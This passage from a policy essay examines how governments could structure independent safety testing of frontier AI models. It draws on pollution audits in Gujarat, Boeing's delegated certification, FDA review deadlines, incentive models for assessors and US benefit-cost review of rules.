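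Random assignment would achieve less in AI because there are so few organisations to assign. If only three firms could test a frontier model properly, each developer would keep meeting the same assessors, and they would have many chances to do each other favours. The government might also hesitate to decertify a dishonest firm because that would remove a third of the country's testing capacity, whereas Gujarat's regulator had no such difficulty finding replacements.

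An assessor might also earn money from the developer by selling it other services. In *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post about New York's AI law, Josephine Schwab points out that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while working as its consultant. Paying AI assessors centrally would have little effect if they could sell the same developers advice or security testing, so a mandate would need to restrict those sales as well.

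However, the small number of developers makes rechecking easier. With about 20 major releases a year, the government could recheck every one. If it rechecked only 20% of them, an assessor who falsified one report would escape detection four times out of five. The computing needed to recheck every release would cost little, but it would be harder to give a second team secure access to exactly the version the first team tested.

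A recheck also reveals less about an AI evaluation than about a factory's emissions. A second team can measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument and learn what the first reading should have been. But if two teams of AI evaluators both give a model poor instructions, both will underestimate its capabilities, and their matching results will seem accurate. Such rechecks would expose invented results but not weak elicitation.

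Governments could test assessors more directly by giving them models with known faults. Duflo and colleagues mention one such theoretical proposal, in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. Changing a factory's pollution would be difficult, but AISI has already prepared models with hidden faults for its auditing game. An agency could mix faulty and sound models into an assessor's ordinary work, count the missed faults and false alarms, and base pay on accuracy. But assessors might learn to recognise the planted models, and a good score at finding planted faults wouldn't guarantee skill at finding unknown ones.

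Higher salaries alone may not improve honesty. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when officials faced a reasonably high chance of an audit. A well-paid official has more to lose from misconduct, but only if someone is likely to discover it. The Great American AI Act draft would allow higher pay at CAISI, which should help the agency recruit, but it would still need a way to check its experts' work.

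### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new aircraft before airlines can fly it. The agency lets selected employees of the manufacturer do part of this work on its behalf. These employees have divided loyalties because they help the FAA judge an aircraft made by the company that pays them.

The arrangement came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. It relied on a single sensor, and most pilots did not know it existed.

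The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* (2020) describes several occasions when Boeing's authorised representatives did not give the FAA important safety information. In 2016, one representative raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly and about faulty sensor data. Colleagues dismissed or did not properly investigate some of these concerns, and he did not pass them on to the FAA. Repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data both contributed to the crashes more than two years later.

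Democratic staff wrote the committee's report and had a political interest in criticising an agency under a Republican administration. But the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, also found that Boeing's arrangement did not ensure that the representatives were independent enough. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA accepted all 14 of the OIG's recommendations, and the OIG still lists two as open.

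The watchdog also concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The process can therefore fail even when its rules are followed. In one simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated, and he considered the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. The House Committee notes that Boeing had no duty to give the FAA this result. An AI mandate could avoid a similar gap by requiring developers to hand over the results of every test of a listed danger, including those they ran for their own purposes.

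Delegation can also influence how a company describes its product. An internal email from 2013 shows that a Boeing representative agreed to a plan to present MCAS as part of an existing system. Boeing expected this to reduce the FAA's requirements and the extra training pilots would need. If the law reserved full review for new models, an AI developer would have a similar reason to call a much more capable model an update. Someone outside the company should therefore decide whether a model counts as new.

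Boeing had certified the MAX as a variation on a 1967 design, and opinions differ on how much this mattered. The House Committee thought a review of the whole aircraft might have revealed the danger. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary consulted a range of experts, who consistently said that certifying the MAX as a new type would not have made it safer. A Boeing engineer later told the Senate that this conclusion was "utterly incorrect".

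Anthropic's draft bill and the EU's rules both rely heavily on developers to test their own models. When a company publishes the results under its own name, readers can at least see the conflict of interest. But Boeing's representatives acted with the FAA's authority, so outsiders could easily mistake their judgement for the government's. An AI law that let a developer's employees certify a model on CAISI's behalf would have the same weakness.

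Delegation can work, and according to the watchdog's summary, the FAA has historically maintained an excellent safety record. An aircraft has far too many parts for government engineers to inspect them all. In AI, the stronger argument for delegation is that the developer's staff know the model best. A mandate could use that knowledge without giving up control by requiring the developer's testers to send their results, and any disagreement among them, directly to the government evaluator. Under a similar rule in aviation, the concerns that the Boeing representative raised in 2016 would have reached the FAA.

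### Experts who move between laboratories and government

Few people can test a frontier model well, and the developers employ many of them. An evaluator may therefore be assessing a former employer, a future one or both. AI policy specialists are also a small group, and they too move to both the companies and the government. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, has 18 named writers and advisers. By the time it appeared in November, one had moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to the California Office of Emergency Services. This is a tiny sample from a single report, and these people work on policy and don't test models.

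The hope of a job with a developer could make an evaluator lenient. It could also make the evaluator more thorough, since finding a subtle danger is a good way to impress a developer that needs skilled testers. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is stronger in AI evaluation. The risk of leniency is probably greatest in decisions outsiders can't see, such as stopping after a first clean result.

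An evaluator who still owns shares in a former employer has a predictable financial interest in the release of its models. Suppose a tester owns $2 million of these shares, and blocking a release would reduce the company's value by 5%. The tester would lose $100,000 by reporting the evidence that led to the block. Requiring evaluators to sell such shares would remove this interest. If they could not sell because the company was private, the agency could keep them from evaluating that company's models.

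An agency could also bar evaluators from testing a former employer's models, or make them wait a year or two before joining a developer. With five major developers, someone who had worked for one could still assess the other four. A long waiting period would hurt recruitment more, because a skilled tester who expected to lose two years of a developer's salary might never join the government. If the agency then hired someone less able, its assessments could become more independent but less accurate. Gujarat's reform did not require this trade-off, because the same auditors produced better reports.

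### Blame for harm and blame for delay

A drug regulator can make a serious mistake by approving a harmful drug or by delaying or rejecting a good one. The first mistake is usually easier to see, because doctors can identify the patients who took the drug and the regulator's approval is on record. If a useful drug arrives late, some patients die of a disease they already had, and nobody can say which of them it would have saved.

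Officials who want to avoid blame have a reason to be too cautious. Frances Kelsey received a medal from President Kennedy for keeping thalidomide off the American market, but a reviewer who approves a good drug six months early is unlikely to receive public recognition for it.

Blame for delay can still grow if the people who are waiting organise. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, write that from the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained more about how slowly the FDA approved drugs than about its rejections. Congress introduced review deadlines in 1992, intending to benefit patients' groups and drug companies. The balance of blame therefore depends partly on politics and can change.

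Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, compared the usual statistical standard for drug approval with the one that would do patients the least harm. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance that a drug with no effect will pass its trial. They calculated that the least harmful figure was roughly 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few treatments. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was a little over 1%, so the usual standard was too lenient.

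If officials feared blame for bad approvals more than blame for delay, that would explain the result for pancreatic cancer but not the one for prostate cancer. A simpler explanation for both is that regulators apply one conventional standard to very different diseases. The study shows that regulators can be far too cautious where patients have the most to gain from a new drug, but it doesn't show that blame causes the caution.

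The earlier illustration shows how one-sided blame could make an AI test useless. In it, a model should be released if its chance of being dangerous is below 2.5%. Suppose the agency that tests the model also decides on its release, and that it counts any harm in full but only a tenth of the benefits the public loses from a delay. It will then hold back any model with more than a 0.25% chance of being dangerous. Even a model that passes the test has a 0.45% chance, so the agency will approve nothing, whatever the test result.

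In AI, however, blame may make evaluators more lenient. The patients whom a delayed drug would have saved can't identify themselves, but a developer whose model is stuck in review knows exactly what it is losing and can tell Congress and the press. Its customers may already have read about the model. But the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model to blame.

Evaluators would also hear complaints about false alarms far more often than they would see a disaster. In the illustration, out of every 1,000 models, the test flags 98 safe ones and passes four dangerous ones. With 20 releases a year, that means about two false alarms a year and one dangerous release every 12 or 13 years. A disaster might end careers, but many evaluators would leave the job before a model they had passed did any serious damage.

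How strongly evaluators feel either kind of blame also depends on what the public learns. Because CAISI doesn't report what its findings lead to, outsiders have little basis for blaming it for a miss or a false alarm. Publishing the main results would expose evaluators to both kinds of blame. Planted models would also help, because a supervisor could judge evaluators on both kinds of error without waiting for a disaster.

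### Approvals just before a deadline

The 1992 law that gave the FDA deadlines for reviewing drugs also let it hire more reviewers, using fees that drug companies agreed to pay in return for faster decisions. Since 1997, the agency has had ten months to review most new drugs and six months for the most urgently needed ones. By 2008, its target was to meet these deadlines for 90% of applications, and the fees covered about half of the $680 million it spent on reviewing new drugs.

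Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008 that the deadlines had made approvals less safe. They compared drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. According to their first figures, 14% of the drugs approved just before a deadline later left the market or needed a "black box" warning, the most severe kind, compared with 3% of the others.

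The FDA could not reproduce these numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, a senior FDA official, pointed out that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter published a correction in July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures for 1993 to 2005 as 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of the 226 others. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but said the FDA's own records had also missed several.

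The corrected percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. A gap that large between the percentages would be unlikely to arise by chance if the two groups were otherwise alike. But with so few cases, a dispute over four or five warnings matters a lot, and the groups may not have been alike. A drug with worrying evidence takes longer to review, so it is more likely to reach the deadline. It is also more likely to cause trouble later, so the deadline could appear harmful even if it had no effect.

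In 2012, Carpenter and colleagues studied a longer period with more measures of safety. They again found that decisions piled up just before the deadline and that drugs approved at that point had more safety problems afterwards. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested that these problems may have arisen because officials near the deadline gave too little attention to a drug's label and to managing its risks, which they usually settle in the final stage of a review.

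In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reported errors in the 2012 data and said the analysis had left out obvious differences between the drugs. After they corrected for both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was no longer statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also challenged the 2008 study, so he was defending his agency's record, as Carpenter was defending his own research.

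There is good evidence that deadlines change when officials decide, since both Carpenter and the FDA's Throckmorton describe drug approvals bunching just before the deadline. It is uncertain whether the rushed approvals are less safe. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that even if they are, deadlines could do more good than harm by bringing useful drugs to patients sooner.

They also give a general reason to expect haste. A missed deadline is easy to see, and Congress can quickly cut the agency's budget in response, while a poor decision may take years to come to light, if it ever does. An evaluator under pressure will therefore tend to sacrifice the quality of the work to meet the deadline. The pressure would be similar in AI, where poor elicitation of a model's capabilities is just as hard to see from outside.

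In the earlier illustration, a test with a sensitivity of 80% made each model worth $7.26 billion to the public on average. If haste reduced the sensitivity to 50% and left the false-alarm rate unchanged, the average would fall to $4.92 billion. An extra month of delay would cost about $0.7 billion, so it would be worthwhile if it restored the original sensitivity. If haste reduced the sensitivity only to 75%, the loss would be about $0.4 billion, and meeting the deadline would be better.

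The American AI Security Act would set review deadlines of 30 or 60 days, much shorter than the FDA's. If a review ran late, the model would be deemed approved and could be released, whereas a drug stays off the market until the FDA finishes its review. An FDA reviewer who runs short of time may approve a drug too readily, while an NSA reviewer may send a hasty warning, as in the Heron example.

Governments would also be slow to discover whether AI deadlines were causing harm. The FDA studies used 13 years of data on 314 drugs and still reached conflicting conclusions. At 20 major releases a year, it would take almost 16 years to collect as many cases, and the models and tests would be very different by then. An agency could learn sooner by repeating some of its last-minute assessments with more time and comparing the results.

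Paying evaluators from a central fund, as in Gujarat, protects an individual evaluator from an individual company, but the industry as a whole may still influence the agency. Congress has to renew the FDA's fee law every few years, for example, which gives drug companies regular opportunities to ask for faster reviews. With only five companies paying for AI evaluation, one that refused to support renewal could threaten a fifth of the money. A permanent levy, or an ordinary budget from Congress, would give developers less to bargain with.

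### Private assessors and the states

State laws have given developers considerable freedom over who assesses them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets companies design their own ways to manage risk and requires them to disclose the evidence. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* reports that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws and says California still needs to strengthen independent evaluation.

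New York's RAISE Act, Schwab writes, requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors but doesn't require it to use any particular kind. The law sets no qualifications for assessors and doesn't require them to send their findings to the state, so a developer could comply by hiring consultants who make only superficial checks. A developer that breaks its own safety framework violates the law, which gives it a reason to promise only what it is sure to deliver.

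Schwab wants New York to require independent assessments by accredited assessors and to forbid confidentiality agreements that keep the findings from regulators. The assessors would check whether the developer's own evaluations were accurate, whether its safeguards held up under attack and whether its framework was adequate. Developers might choose their own assessors for about the first 18 months, while the state built the new system.

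Accreditation would exclude unqualified assessors, but evidence from Gujarat suggests that it wouldn't be enough to prevent false reports. Auditors there were already certified, could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports, and sent their findings to the regulator, yet false reports were common until researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors. Accreditation and reporting to the regulator are more likely to work if the state also assigns the assessors and rechecks some of their work.

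As introduced, SB 813, a California bill from 2025, would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certification would help a developer defend itself in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. This would encourage developers to seek certification, but also make a lenient certifier more valuable to them. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would make AI auditors enrol with the state and let people report misconduct by auditors. Such reports could expose some bad audits, but in Gujarat the audit system continued even though everyone involved knew it was unreliable.

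### Paying assessors for catches, or for not missing

If a government took over paying the assessors, it would have to decide what to pay them for. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show how one seemingly obvious choice, a bounty for each unsafe company an assessor catches, can fail.

In this model, the government requires AI companies to submit to private regulators, which act as assessors. Each assessor first decides whether to invest in good methods. In the main example, good methods cost the assessor 1 unit and give it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, while poor methods cost nothing and never catch one. Companies see whether their assessor has good methods before they decide whether to develop AI safely. Some always develop it safely, some never do, and some do so only when the assessor has good methods.

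The government can offer two kinds of reward. A bounty pays the assessor only for catching an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every assessor, but the government takes it back from any that let an unsafe company through. The table shows an assessor's profit when either reward is worth 1.2 units. Companies compete in pairs, and if both are unsafe, the assessor has to catch both to keep the vigilant payment.

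| How companies behave | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant payment, high quality | Vigilant payment, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the assessor is good | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The last row matters most. A good assessor makes these companies behave safely, so it catches nobody and earns no bounty. It would do better to stop investing, but then the companies would become unsafe again. A larger bounty would not help, because the assessor would still have no catches to claim it for. The vigilant payment rewards the assessor for deterring unsafe behavior even when it catches nobody.

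For these companies, the vigilant payment g makes high quality worthwhile if

g > c / (1 − q²)

where c is the extra cost of high quality and q is the chance that a low-quality assessor catches an unsafe company. When q is zero, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost. If a poor assessor had a 60% chance of catching each company, the payment would have to be more than 1.56 times the extra cost, since even a poor assessor would often keep the money.

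The other rows show why the vigilant payment is not a complete solution. If companies are always safe, an assessor can save money by cutting quality, and some companies may then start taking risks. If companies are always unsafe, even a good assessor loses its payment so often that investing in quality isn't worthwhile. Bova and colleagues simulated 50 assessors and 50 companies that copied whichever of their peers were doing best. Vigilant payments produced many good assessors in the cases where society needed them, but not all assessors became good. A much larger payment would produce more, but it would also slow down companies whose work carried little risk.

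The simulation contains no data from real assessors, and frontier AI has far fewer than 50 developers. Companies in the simulation also cannot shop around for a lenient assessor, which was the main problem in Gujarat. The Gujarat experiment supports taking the choice and payment of assessors away from the developer, while the simulation supports paying assessors even when they find nothing.

A vigilant payment also depends on the government discovering what an assessor has missed. Bova and colleagues accept that private assessors cannot replace a government body that monitors AI companies itself. If the government waited for an attack to reveal each miss, it might pay poor assessors for years. To find misses sooner, it would need rechecks or planted models, and it would have to hire some of the scarce experts that private assessment was supposed to let it do without.

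## Benefit-cost review and its effect on the assessment

A US agency that writes an AI testing rule may have to show that the rule is worth its cost. Evaluators may also have to judge whether the benefits of releasing a particular model outweigh its dangers, as private assessors would under the FRONTIER Act. Review of the rule happens before any testing begins, but it can affect how much time evaluators have, which models they evaluate and how much they spend. A benefit-cost test for each release affects every assessment they write.

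### How the United States reviews a rule

President Ford first required economic analysis of major rules in 1975, when inflation was high and many people suspected that regulation was adding to it. President Reagan strengthened the system in 1981, according to the Mercatus Center's *A Primer on Regulatory Impact Analysis*. He assigned the review of rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small office within the White House budget office. In 1993 President Clinton replaced Reagan's order with Executive Order 12866, which kept most of the system and remains in force.

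The order's fullest requirements apply to "economically significant" rules. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) defines these mainly as rules that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The Biden administration had raised the figure to $200 million. An AI testing mandate would probably exceed either threshold, since in the earlier illustration a month's delay to one model costs about $700 million.

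The review has five main steps:

1. The agency drafts the rule and an economic analysis. According to the Mercatus Center, a complete analysis describes the problem, the result the agency wants, the other ways of achieving it, and the benefits and costs of each.
2. The agency sends both documents to OIRA, which has up to 90 days to review them and can take 30 more. OIRA also gathers objections from other agencies and White House offices.
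3. OIRA clears the rule or returns it to the agency, which can also withdraw it. Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* tracks the outcomes, and the most common is clearance after changes.
4. The agency publishes the proposal, considers comments from the public and sends the final version back to OIRA.
5. Anyone the final rule harms can challenge it in court if they have a legal basis.

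OIRA rarely rejects a rule outright. Susan Dudley, who headed OIRA under President George W. Bush, reported in 2022 that agencies withdrew about 6% of rules during review and that OIRA returned fewer than 1%. These figures understate OIRA's influence, because an agency that expects OIRA to object may weaken a rule before submitting it or never propose it.

Two full OIRA reviews could take 240 days, longer than the 180 days the FRONTIER Act allows for its licensing rules. OIRA would have to work faster than usual, or the agency would miss its deadline.

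Courts overturn about 30% of challenged rules, but usually because of problems with the agency's procedure or legal authority. Judges can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency doesn't adequately justify its choices, including those in its economic analysis. They generally accept a disputed estimate if the agency explains it. In one case, a court upheld a data-collection rule meant to help prevent financial crises, although the agency had described the benefits without quantifying them. An agency could defend an AI testing rule in much the same way.

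Legal authority may be a bigger problem. In 2022 the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress for some far-reaching rules, and in 2024 it stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. A court could therefore strike down an AI mandate that Congress had not clearly authorised, even if the economic analysis behind it was excellent.

### Changes since 2025

OIRA's main guidance on economic analysis is Circular A-4. The Biden administration rewrote it in November 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* lists the main features of the new version, including a discount rate of 2%, extra weight for effects on poorer people and a global view of benefits and costs. The Trump administration withdrew that version in early 2025 and restored the 2003 one, which uses discount rates of 3% and 7% and focuses on effects within the United States.

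A discount rate reduces the value of future benefits and costs. Preventing a $1 trillion loss 30 years from now is worth about $550 billion today at a 2% rate, about $410 billion at 3%, and about $130 billion at 7%. The choice of rate would matter little for a cyberattack that testing might prevent this year, but a great deal for dangers that take decades to appear.

Executive Order 14192, from early 2025, also requires an agency to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal whenever it issues a significant new one. The Department of Transportation wrote this requirement into its procedures in April 2026, according to National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026). The order exempts national security rules, which might include a testing mandate for dangerous AI models. Without that exemption, an agency could not issue even a rule with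 large net benefits until it had identified at least ten others to repeal.

In October 2025, OIRA issued a memo that made it easier to repeal rules. JD Supra's *OIRA Memo on Agency Deregulation* reports that OIRA now aims to review most deregulatory actions within 28 days, and repeals of plainly unlawful rules within 14. The memo also encourages agencies to skip public comment when they repeal rules they consider unlawful, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives*. OIRA could therefore spend 120 days reviewing a new AI testing rule, but only 28 days reviewing a later administration's proposal to repeal it.

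Stuart Shapiro, who worked at OIRA from 1998 to 2003, argues that the memo weakens economic analysis. In The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, he points out that agencies no longer have to quantify some benefits of deregulation, such as greater private freedom. He adds that when analysis conflicted with a president's preference, the preference almost always won, but he thinks earlier presidents at least tried to appear to respect the analysis.

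Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) make a similar criticism in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*. They describe a policy of repealing rules that no statute requires, regardless of their benefits and costs, as a major departure from 45 years of practice. As their title suggests, they prefer Reagan's approach, so they don't object to economic review itself.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) went further in January 2026, when it stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of its air pollution rules. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the agency's reason was that the old figures suggested more certainty than the evidence justified. The EPA still planned to estimate how much pollution its rules would prevent, but a comparison of dollar amounts alone would include the costs to industry and none of the health benefits.

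### Whether OIRA would review an AI testing rule

Under the American AI Security Act, the Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA, according to MeriTalk. OIRA normally reviews significant Commerce rules, but Executive Order 12866 exempts rules that concern a military or foreign affairs function. Officials could claim the exemption because the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, would look for weapons capabilities. They might not succeed, since the rule would govern private companies that mostly sell civilian products. Congress could settle the question by exempting the rule or requiring a review.

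OIRA would probably not review the NSA's decision about a particular model in either case, because the executive order covers rules that apply generally, not individual decisions made under them. OIRA would affect an NSA evaluator mainly through the text of the rule, which might set the score that triggers a full review or limit what evaluators can ask a developer for.

Congress could once avoid OIRA review by giving a task to an independent commission, whose members the president couldn't freely dismiss. Executive Order 14215 changed this in February 2025. The White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) explains how historically independent regulators should comply with Executive Order 12866. A new AI commission would therefore probably need an explicit exemption in its founding law to avoid review.

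Some experts want more exemptions. In *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, Speck (2026) describes an argument by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center that OIRA's form of analysis gives no useful guidance on rules about taxes and government payments. The argument for exempting AI testing would be different, because it makes sense to weigh the benefits and costs of testing, but nobody can yet estimate the main benefit with confidence.

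### A break-even calculation

When analysts can't estimate a benefit, they can work out how large it would have to be to justify the cost. Suppose that mandatory reviews cost $2 billion a year in testing and delay, and that their purpose is to prevent a disaster that would cause $1 trillion in losses. They pay for themselves if

reduction in the yearly chance of disaster ≥ yearly cost ÷ loss from the disaster

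The yearly chance would have to fall by at least $2 billion divided by $1 trillion, or 0.2 percentage points. A drop from 1% to 0.8% would be just enough.

The $2 billion figure is based on short reviews. With 20 major releases a year and $100 million spent on testing, it covers a delay of about four days per model, using the earlier figure of $700 million per model for each month of delay. If every model were delayed a month, the delays alone would cost about $14 billion.

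| Loss from the disaster | Reduction needed if reviews cost $2bn a year | Reduction needed if they cost $14bn a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100bn | 2 percentage points | 14 percentage points |
| $400bn | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| $1tn | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| $10tn | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The mandate could achieve such a reduction only if the disaster were likely enough without it. If the yearly chance was only 0.1%, even a perfect mandate could not reduce it by 0.2 percentage points. If the mandate would prevent half of these disasters, the chance would have to be at least 0.4% a year. Models beyond the law's reach would make the mandate less effective and raise the required chance.

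The earlier illustration, in which 2% of models were dangerous, implied a much larger benefit. With 20 releases a year, testing would avoid $128 billion in expected harm annually, far more than either cost in the table. The break-even calculation is more useful to someone who doubts the 2% figure, because it shows how much lower the danger could be before a mandate stopped being worthwhile.

A government that declines to require testing because it costs too much is making a judgement about the risk. In this example, it is assuming that testing would reduce the yearly chance of disaster by less than 0.2 percentage points. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argue that estimating the risk from artificial general intelligence isn't meaningful because there are no past data to check the estimates against. That objection applies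 to the government's assumption too.

Ten years without a disaster would be almost no evidence that the mandate had worked, or that it had been unnecessary. If the yearly chance of disaster was 1% without the mandate, a decade would pass without one about 90% of the time. If the mandate reduced the yearly chance to 0.8%, the figure would be about 92%.

### Benefits that are hard to price

The $1 trillion might include only damaged property and lost output. American agencies also value preventing deaths, recently at about $13 million per life. If the disaster killed 100,000 people, that would add $1.3 trillion to the loss, and the mandate would need to reduce the yearly chance of disaster by just under 0.09 points. If the agency left deaths out of the dollar total, as the EPA now does for air pollution, the required reduction would go back up to 0.2 points.

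The result also depends on whose losses the analysis counts. If half of the $1 trillion loss fell on people in other countries, an analysis that counted only domestic effects would require a reduction of 0.4 points. The mandate would look half as valuable, even though it would protect the same people.

Some effects have no accepted price, such as public panic, the weakening of an alliance, or what governments learn from testing. Analysts can still calculate how much these effects would have to be worth to justify a mandate. Suppose a mandate cost $2 billion a year, and experts thought that testing would reduce the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.15 percentage points. The measured benefit would be $1.5 billion a year, so the mandate would be justified if the other benefits were worth at least $500 million a year. An official would still have to judge whether they were, but everyone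 could see what the decision depended on.

For the worst disasters, the value of lives lost doesn't capture the full harm, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent all future lives, as Livermore (2022) notes in *Catastrophic Risk Review*. He also gives an extreme example of discounting, in which a trillion-dollar harm 500 years from now, discounted at 5% a year, is worth only a little over $25 today.

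### How review could improve a testing rule

Benefit-cost review obliges an agency to consider alternatives to the first plausible design, which it may otherwise choose when under pressure to act. Commerce might compare a 30-day review of every model with a few days of automated testing followed by a full review of the models that did worst. To show which was better, it would have to estimate how many dangerous models each would miss and how many safe ones each would delay. If it could not give these figures, it would have a reason to measure them, perhaps by testing its evaluators on models with hidden faults.

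Publishing the analysis also exposes the agency's assumptions. If Commerce assumed that its tests caught 80% of dangerous models, outside researchers could challenge the figure during the public comment period. The Mercatus Center considers even the current, imperfect system better than nothing because it makes agencies give some evidence-based justification.

OIRA can also bring in knowledge that the agency lacks. Cass Sunstein, who headed the office under President Obama, described its main role as gathering information from across the government. For example, health officials might notice that a Commerce rule leaves out an important biological danger, and NSA staff might point out that a proposed hacking test is out of date.

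A good review might stop a rule that would do harm. A reviewer who asked how every company would respond would have a better chance of noticing the backfiring effect that Laufer and colleagues described, which an agency might overlook if it looked only at the companies it planned to regulate.

### The quality of actual analyses

These advantages depend on agencies doing the analysis well, and they often have not. In *Assessing Regulatory Impact Analyses* (2000), Robert Hahn and colleagues examined 48 analyses of major health, safety and environmental rules from 1996 to 1999. Agencies calculated net benefits for only 29% of the rules. They discussed no alternatives in 27% of the analyses, and quantified the alternatives' benefits and costs in only 31%.

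The study is old, and a missing number doesn't always mean poor work, since some benefits can't be priced. But the Mercatus Center, writing during the Biden administration, found that many analyses still lacked basic elements such as a list of alternatives. It concluded that OIRA had given presidents more control over agencies, but that its effect on the quality of analysis was far less clear.

Forecasts of cost can also be wrong. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared cost predictions for 28 rules with later evidence. The predictions were too high for 14 rules and too low for three. Some of the rules also had less effect than regulators had expected, so the overestimates don't prove that the rules were better value than predicted. But they suggest that an agency should treat both a developer's and its own forecasts of the cost of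 AI testing with caution.

Many agencies decide what a rule should contain before they analyse it, so the analysis can't improve the decision and may exist mainly to defend it. Hahn and Paul Tetlock reviewed the evidence in 2008 and concluded that economic analysis had had little effect on regulation.

During the first Trump administration, the government used a benefit-cost analysis to support weaker emissions rules for cars. One of its calculations implied that making cars cheaper would reduce demand for them, the opposite of what economists would normally expect. OIRA reviewed the analysis but did not stop it. Political support for a rule can evidently matter more than errors in its analysis.

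Robinson notes in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that the White House budget office both oversees agencies' analyses and issues the guidance on how to do them. An office that reports to the president will find it hard to reject an analysis that supports the president's policy. The Mercatus Center suggests that an executive office check whether rules fit the president's priorities and that a legislative office produce independent analysis. West Virginia already has such a legislative office, run by an economist with four analysts.

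### How review could weaken the assessment

Review is unlikely to stop an AI testing rule that the president strongly supports. The president can fire OIRA's head, and most analyses are too thin to give the office a strong economic reason to object. A president who opposed testing could block the rule without any analysis. Review therefore matters most when the White House wants some kind of rule but has no firm view on the details.

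In that situation, OIRA is more likely to change a rule's details than to reject the whole rule. It has the most influence over narrow, technical rules whose costs analysts can calculate. An AI testing rule might have several such details that affect the rigour of the evaluation, including the number of days for a review, the computing budget for each test and the score that triggers a closer look.

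Suppose Commerce proposes a 20-day review and OIRA asks whether ten days would do. In the illustration, cutting ten days would save about $230 million per model, or $4.7 billion a year for 20 models, but nobody knows how many additional dangerous models evaluators would miss. If Commerce couldn't estimate that number, it might keep the mandate but accept a shorter review with weaker tests, even if the missed dangers would cost more than the delay.

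OIRA effectively has a veto over the agency's rule, and economists have modelled how such a veto changes an agency's effort. An agency facing a veto might also choose tests that are easy to defend over tests that find more. For example, a multiple-choice biology exam gives a neat score at a known cost. A week of careful elicitation is harder to justify in advance because it costs more and may find nothing.

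The review itself also delays testing. If OIRA takes 120 days to review a testing rule and developers release 20 major models a year at an even rate, they will release six or seven models before the review ends. An interim rule could require developers to give evaluators access during that time, without giving anyone new power to block releases.

### Dangers that no agency addresses

OIRA reviews the rules that agencies propose, but has little influence over what they choose to work on. Livermore argues that this is the main reason benefit-cost analysis has contributed so little to controlling catastrophic risks. OIRA can object to a wasteful rule, but when an agency ignores a danger it could reduce cheaply, there is usually no proposal for OIRA to review.

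This arrangement would work well if agencies always tried to regulate too much. The economist William Niskanen argued that agency heads seek larger budgets and broader powers. If he is right, the most useful check is one that limits regulation. Livermore thinks Niskanen's account is too simple, because officials don't earn more when their agency grows, and new powers bring hostile hearings and lawsuits. A rule can also take years of work and then fail in court, while courts rarely force an agency to act.

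Livermore gives three reasons to expect neglect of catastrophic risks in particular. The law often doesn't make any one agency responsible for them. Most of the people they threaten can't vote in the next American election, because they live abroad or haven't been born. And people find very small probabilities hard to think about. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of an asteroid strike seems negligible, but over 50,000 years it adds up to about 5%. He accepts that psychology can also have the opposite effect, since people tend to exaggerate vivid or dreaded risks.

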